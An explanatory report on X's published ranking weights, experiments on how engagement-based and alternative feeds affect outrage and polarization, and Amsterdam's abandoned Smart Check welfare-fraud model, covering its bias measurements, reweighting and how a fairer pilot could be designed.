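
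Twitter, now called X, published part of its ranking code in 2023. A like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply that the author answered counted as much as 75 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's CSMaP. X released much more on August 13, 2026, including its working weights (Antipov 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). The model makes about 60 predictions for each post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's account of that code. The table gives some of the August weights. The figure for "not interested" comes from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

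| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Reply to an original post, if the viewer and author follow each other | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Marking the post "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

If the viewer and the authors do not follow each other, post A scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 from likes and replies, and post B scores 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42. But a 1% predicted chance that the viewer will mark B "not interested" would subtract 0.432, lowering B's score to −0.012.

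These weights multiply the predicted chance that a given viewer will respond, not the number of people who already have. Some users misread them and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234/0.5 = 468. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to affect the order at all.

X adjusts each post's score before sorting the posts. For example, it multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account, and by 0.625 if the post is the second by the same author.

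X has also kept changing the weights. By December, according to Mick, a like was worth 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72. The penalty had grown, but its equivalent in likes had fallen from about 86 to 79 because the weight of a like had risen proportionally more. Commenters under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* pointed out that outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

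### How publishers write for the weights

Publishers who know or guess the weights can tailor posts to them, an example of Goodhart's law. If adding "Do you agree?" to post A raises the chance of a reply from 2% to 6%, the post's score under X's August weights rises from 0.15 to 0.35, even though the post is no more informative or enjoyable.

According to documents the Wall Street Journal obtained, a political party in Poland told Facebook that the party had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones because of the company's 2018 algorithm change. That figure is the party's own estimate, and it does not show how other publishers responded. About two weeks after X's August release, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) advised musicians on what the code meant for their videos, replies and links.

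A platform can try to stop ranking posts higher for soliciting engagement. In November 2026, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies to such a post do not count toward its rank. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in use, because one switch is missing from the public code. Such a rule also depends on a classifier that can distinguish a plea for replies from a sincere question.

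### Why people click on posts they do not value

People do not always act on their considered preferences. In a model by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, a person decides whether to start watching by considered judgment and when to stop by impulse.

Suppose a person values language lessons more than funny clips. Impulse makes them stop after 20% of lessons but only 5% of clips, so they watch an average of 1/0.20 = 5 lessons or 1/0.05 = 20 clips in a row. A platform that maximizes the number of videos watched will show clips, and its data will seem to confirm that this person prefers clips.

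The person could teach the platform otherwise by refusing to start on the clips. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to work out what this takes. In the example, the person would have to accept clips less than a quarter of the time (0.05/0.20). Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Shirali proves that a button requiring a little effort can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to look. These results are mathematical, and the study did not test them with people using a real feed.

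Impulsive responses may also be easier to predict. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that quick emotional reactions are more frequent and vary less from person to person than considered judgments, so a model trained on behavior learns them best.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people don't always value what they click on. A ProMarket article by one of the researchers describes a survey experiment in which 4,120 people saw posts of varying toxicity (rudeness or hostility). Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked participants how much money they would want for reading similar posts again. By this measure, some but not all toxic posts made people worse off, so a click on a toxic post is not always a mistake.

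### What engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's feed matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

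The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How the reader felt about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

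If anger follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means that the average tweet in the engagement-based feed was angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. Participants slightly preferred the engagement-based feed overall but liked its political tweets less. They were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and their ratings captured only immediate reactions.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which 715 X users completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values and researchers scored the posts in their feeds on the same values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed. Replies may explain part of this, since people often reply to posts that anger them.

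In both studies, X controlled the algorithm. William Brady and colleagues avoided this by building their own feeds on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders do so. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes their test, published in *Nature*. They randomly gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election:

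- an engagement-based feed
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often, and more to constructive ones.

The engagement-based feed raised the amount of moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents. Their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly. After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may differ on a network with more political conflict.

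### Switching the algorithm off and on

The largest experiments on political attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly assigned some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not change detectably, and neither did their affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one.

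Related experiments had similar results. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 Facebook users and showed some of them about a third less content from politically like-minded sources, with no measurable effect on their attitudes. In other experiments, researchers removed reshared posts or political ads and also found no effect on polarization.

These experiments tested what happens when people stop using an algorithmic feed or see less of one kind of content, but not what happens when people start using such a feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both starting and stopping in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic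 one.

The table gives the effects in percentage points. Every effect in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
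| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Turning on the algorithm made opinions more conservative, mainly among Republicans and independents. It did not detectably change which party people supported or their affective polarization. The algorithmic feed contained a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological one. Posts from news organizations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists were 27% more common.

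The researchers' main explanation for the difference between the columns is that people keep following accounts they find through the algorithm. If someone follows 50 accounts they chose themselves and 20 that the algorithm recommended, they will still see posts from all 70 after switching to the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off therefore does not undo its past effects.

The data give some support for this. The researchers compared what people who started with the chronological feed would see with the algorithm off. Those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who had not. But this comparison used a small part of the sample.

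The two columns also describe different people. X uses the algorithmic feed by default, so those who began with the chronological one had chosen it. They were slightly older and more educated and used X more often. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also differ in personality. Randomly assigning new users to one of the two feeds from their first day would avoid this problem.

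### Moving particular kinds of posts

A chronological feed changes many things at once, so its effects may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one thing in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025). A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model to detect posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

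The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the feeds changed for the last seven. Of the 1,256 participants, 727 were in a test that moved these posts down and 529 were in a test that added more of them. Each test had its own control group. People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects only just reached statistical significance. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were using the feed, but this effect did not appear in a survey after the experiment.

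In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that either left their feeds alone or applied one of five changes, three of which came from a competition among researchers. The table shows each change's effect on an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations.

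| Change to the feed | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|
| Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
| Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Added news from credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |
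| All five together | −0.027 |

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The effect includes a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between feelings about the two parties, which the researchers compare with an average rise of about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades.

The evidence for this small effect is moderately strong. All five feed changes had effects in the same direction, and the researchers had announced in advance that they would combine them. But they had also announced ten main outcomes, and only three showed significant effects. If the outcomes were independent and the feeds affected none of them, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. The feed changes did not significantly affect well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

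The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on phones. Changing both might have a larger effect.

### Why the findings differ

Some of these results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Tests by Milli and Brady and their colleagues showed that engagement ranking selects angrier or more divisive posts. This does not mean the posts change anyone's lasting attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions on current issues, which may be easier to shift than feelings about a party.

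The experiments also changed feeds in different ways. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of one kind of hostile post from people's feeds. Meta's chronological feeds reduced incivility on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content, so one change may have offset the other.

Small studies can also miss small effects. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a difference of 0.027 standard deviations with a single survey takes about 21,500 people in each group, though surveying the same people before and after takes fewer. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, their combined measure of partisanship and polarization changed by −0.004 standard deviations. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.035, so this result is compatible with an effect as large as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

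Switching off the algorithm has little effect on Meta's platforms as well as X, possibly because users keep following the same accounts. Nobody has tested this explanation on Meta's platforms by switching the algorithm on. The timing of the Meta experiment may also have affected its results. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its standard feed around the 2020 election to show less untrustworthy news. If so, the experiment compared the chronological feed with this temporary version of the algorithm rather than the usual one.

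None of the experiments measured how publishers adapt. Each changed the feeds of a few thousand people at most, too few to give publishers a reason to write differently. If a whole platform stopped rewarding outrage, publishers might produce less of it, and then even people with chronological feeds would see less. An experiment described in ProMarket suggests a related effect. When a browser extension hid toxic posts from some users, those users' own posts became less toxic.

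### Asking people what they want

The most direct alternative to ranking posts by engagement is to rank them by users' stated preferences. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten they said they most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's.

But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preferences may favor views people agree with and make their feeds more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without such attacks, the feed contained far fewer of them and did not become more one-sided. A real platform could choose from thousands of posts instead of 20, so it might also find civil posts from the other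 side that people would welcome.

Platforms collect stated preferences mainly through surveys, and few people answer them. Suppose a platform records 10 million views of posts. If 4% lead to a like, it gets 400,000 likes. If it attaches a question to one view in 1,000 and 5% of people answer, it gets 500 answers. It can train a model on those answers to predict everyone else's, but the people who respond may not be representative.

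### Ranking by approval across divides

Bridging favors posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users. Post C gets approval from 90% of the left and 20% of the right, and post D from 50% of each. Ranking by average approval puts C first, 55% to 50%. A bridging system that ranks by each post's lower approval figure puts D first, 50% to 20%.

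The same rule can rank an accurate post low because one side does not want to hear it. If 85% of one group and 25% of the other approve of a report of police misconduct, it will rank below a picture of a dog that 60% of each group likes. The platform also has to decide which divide between groups matters, and the answer may differ by country.

The evidence for bridging alone is still weak. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, ranking constructive posts higher had a significant effect only when the feed also ranked hostile posts lower, and the difference between the feeds with and without that second change was not significant. Choosing posts likely to interest both parties also had no significant effect.

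Changes like these can also make a feed less pleasant. Across all five, an index of users' experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations. It fell most for people who got extra news (0.068) or posts that challenged stereotypes (0.064). The researchers do not know why, but both changes could replace posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

### Giving users control

A platform can instead let people adjust their own feeds, for example with a "not interested" button. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the large weight Twitter gave such feedback in 2023, because it let people improve their feeds with a little effort. It also welcomed Twitter's apparent decision not to count pauses on a post, since people stare at things they would never choose to share. X's August 2026 code gives viewing time a small weight.

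Settings help only the people who use them. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 76% of participants had been using the default feed, so a platform that relies on settings will still decide what most people see.

People can also use controls to change what others see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to do this. Some wanted to promote authors whose work they thought the algorithm suppressed. The researchers prove that such a campaign can improve recommendations for a minority whose tastes the system has not learned. A network of fake accounts could use the same method to promote spam.

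### The case for engagement

Engagement data are plentiful and cheap to collect, and they cover every active user. They also arrive within seconds, so a system can quickly detect that someone has lost interest in a topic. Survey answers also contain errors. People may say they want serious news because they would like to be someone who reads it, and then ignore it.

In the study by Milli and colleagues, participants slightly preferred engagement ranking's selection across all topics, and its clearest failure was in politics. Chronological ranking also has faults, since it favors accounts that post often, and on Meta's platforms it showed people more untrustworthy content.

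Platforms earn money from advertising, so they have a financial reason to keep people engaged. The experiment that hid toxic posts followed 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube over six weeks, and time on Facebook fell by about 9%. Some of those users spent more time on other sites, such as Reddit. If only one platform removes toxic posts, it may lose business to competitors that keep them.

Other experiments found smaller losses of engagement. Piccardi and colleagues detected no change, although their study was too small to rule one out. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the new feeds reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. X's existing feed apparently did not maximize even the time people spent on the site.

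A platform can also keep engagement in the score and add a term for predicted survey answers. Under X's August weights, post A scored 0.15 and post B 0.42. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of people would say they want more posts like A, but only 20% would say so of B. If the survey term has weight w, the scores become

A: 0.15 + 0.6w

B: 0.42 + 0.2w

A replaces B in first place if w is above 0.675. The platform could try several values of w on random groups of users and measure how much viewing time it loses for each gain in satisfaction. It would still have to decide how much viewing time to give up.

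## Testing a system in a pilot before relying on it

A platform can try a new ranking on some of its users and reverse it the next day. A public agency can similarly run a pilot, using a new system on real cases for a limited time before deciding whether to keep it. In 2023 Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and then abandoned it.

The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, which had investigated Rotterdam's model and was now working with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Such access is unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes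 that there are few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use.

### What Amsterdam built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. The city wanted the Smart Check algorithm to take over the first screening, so that it could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also hoped to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess.

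The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the application was "investigation-worthy", a proxy that relied on staff judgment. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says the city admitted that the labeling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labeled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

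The model used 15 features, including a person's assets, past benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and likely proxies for them such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual features. The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, told the city to stop. The council argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some features in response but continued the project.

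### Bias in the first model

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table compares the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens in four ways.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
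| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but against Dutch applicants by the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. When the city checked its caseworkers the same way, it found the opposite pattern, with more wrongful flags for women and Dutch citizens.

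The city decided to equalize the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This does not protect innocent people in each group equally. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city had cut wrongful flags to 13.7% of the non-Dutch group, it would still have wrongly flagged 34% of the innocent non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% of the innocent Dutch applicants.

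Since the model had no access to nationality, the gap probably comes from proxy features, biased labels or both. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with foreigners' applications, the model would have learned to do the same. Distinguishing the two causes would require a measure of errors in applications that does not depend on caseworkers' judgment.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training records. The aim was to break the link between nationality and the label, not to make a small group count for more. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labeled investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labeled. The city could count each labeled Western record 1.25 times and each labeled non-Western record 0.83 times, then swap these weights for the unlabeled records. Both groups would then have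 a weighted rate of 50%, so inferring nationality from other features would not help the model predict the label.

In tests on the earlier applications, this almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. The city's internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants that the city had not tried to correct.

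Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting by nationality might leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women. Reweighting is also meant to remove any difference between the groups' labels, whether it came from caseworkers' prejudice or from a real difference in how often applications contained errors.

### What changed in the pilot

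The pilot ran for several months in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and Lighthouse Reports found that its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely than non-Dutch people. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often.

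Accounts of the pilot conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, describes staff checking applications that the model had already labeled. This check involves a person but does not show which applications caseworkers would have flagged on their own.

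The extra flags probably came from a threshold that was too low. Suppose a model is well calibrated on data in which half the cases need investigation, so a score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44. If only 7% of new applications need investigation, and nothing else has changed, those odds must be multiplied by 7/93. An application with the same score then has about a 9% chance of needing investigation. This is a fault in the sample, and the city could have corrected it by raising the threshold.

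The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the people applying in 2023 may have differed from those who applied in 2021. Staff judgments could also have produced it. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 50 in each group need no investigation. If staff mistakenly confirm 10 of the wrongful flags on non-Dutch applicants, the records will show 50 false positives for the Dutch and 40 for the non-Dutch, and the model will look biased against the Dutch.

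Some of the reversal may be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. The gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the true gap could be zero. If both rates were twice as high, the gap would be slightly larger than its margin of error.

### Why tests on old data were not enough

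The city used the old applications both to find the bias and to check that it had fixed it. Adjusting a model until the gap disappears in one set of records partly fits the model to chance patterns in those records. The test would have been stronger if the city had set aside some applications and tested the model on them only once, after the last change.

The old records also had selective labels. The experts had re-examined only the applications that the first model flagged, so for any that only the reweighted model flagged, the city had just the original caseworker's decision.

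A pilot can show how staff respond to the model's labels and whether the mix of applicants changes, which even a perfect set of old records could not. This works only if the pilot is designed so that its results can be interpreted.

### Designing a pilot that can give an answer

The most important part of a pilot is a comparison group. A city could randomly assign each new application to screening by a caseworker or by the model. Or it could have both screen every application independently, which makes better use of a small number of cases. Suppose the city does this with 2,000 applications and investigates every applicant whom either the caseworker or the model flags, plus a random sample of the rest.

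| Flagged by | Applications | Investigated | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Caseworker only | 80 | 80 | 24 |
| Model only | 80 | 80 | 32 |
| Neither | 1,780 | 200 | 4 |

The caseworkers were right about 60 of their 140 flags (43%) and the model about 68 of 140 (49%). The difference comes from the cases where they disagreed, which split 32 to 24 in the model's favor and could easily be chance. The random sample is the only evidence about problems that both missed. Finding four problems in 200 cases suggests about 36 in the whole group, but the true number could plausibly be from 10 to 90.

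The investigators should not know who flagged an application, or whether anyone did. If they know the model gave it a high score, they may look harder for a mistake and find one, which makes the model seem more accurate than it is. The city can mix all 420 cases and remove the scores. It can also give some cases to two investigators to find out how often they agree.

The pilot also has to be large enough to compare groups. It needs about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 12.2%, by the formula used earlier for error rates. Amsterdam's pilot scored nearly 1,600 people in three to five months, so reaching the 6,400 needed for two groups would have taken at least a year. Comparing a smaller group, such as migrant women, with other applicants would have taken much longer.

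The city should record results for every group it can lawfully identify, but decide beforehand which comparisons will determine the pilot's outcome. Lighthouse Reports examined eight demographic divisions, and with that many, at least one could easily show a significant gap by chance.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot ended because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

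No pilot can provide that certainty, because every measured gap has a margin of error. A city can instead choose the largest gap it would accept, and make three rules before it starts:

- Stop if the whole plausible range for the gap is above the limit.
- Adopt the model if the whole range is below the limit and the model finds problems more efficiently than caseworkers.
- Otherwise continue, up to a fixed number of cases, and then stop.

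If the limit is 3 percentage points and the measured gap is 2.2 with a margin of 3.1, the range runs from −0.9 to 5.3, and the city would continue. The city also has to plan how often to check the results. If there is no real gap and it checks five times during the pilot, using the usual 5% standard each time, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. Standard methods correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

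The limit should take the existing process into account. A model with a gap of 3 points may be an improvement if caseworkers have a gap of 5, although the people it newly disadvantages may disagree. The city should also be able to stop the pilot immediately if it seriously harms an individual, regardless of the averages.

### What EU law will require

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for welfare are high-risk. The data used to train and test such systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent them. Before a system goes into service, they must also test it against measures and thresholds set in advance.

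The Act does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and it does not require a randomized comparison with the process a system replaces. A developer could therefore meet the testing duty and still not know whether the system is better than caseworkers. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as welfare, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

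### What the case shows about fair systems

De Zwart thinks the project was wrong from the start. He told the journalists that the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He considers it illegitimate to judge people by data on past behavior when nobody can really predict what they will do. The Participation Council had reached a similar conclusion before the pilot began.

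Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased in its own analysis. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

The case is weak evidence that careful design can never make such a system fair. The city trained the model on subjective labels from an unrepresentative sample, apparently used a threshold that was too low, and ended the pilot before it could measure the gaps precisely. A better attempt might have succeeded. The pilot worked as a safeguard, since the city stopped using the model after a few months. It was less successful as an experiment, because it did not establish why the bias changed or whether the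 model was better than caseworkers.

Critics also questioned whether the project was worthwhile, even if its bias could be fixed. The city spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Council member Elisabeth IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That model could have the same faults in its labels and sample, but a person it wrongly flagged might get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.
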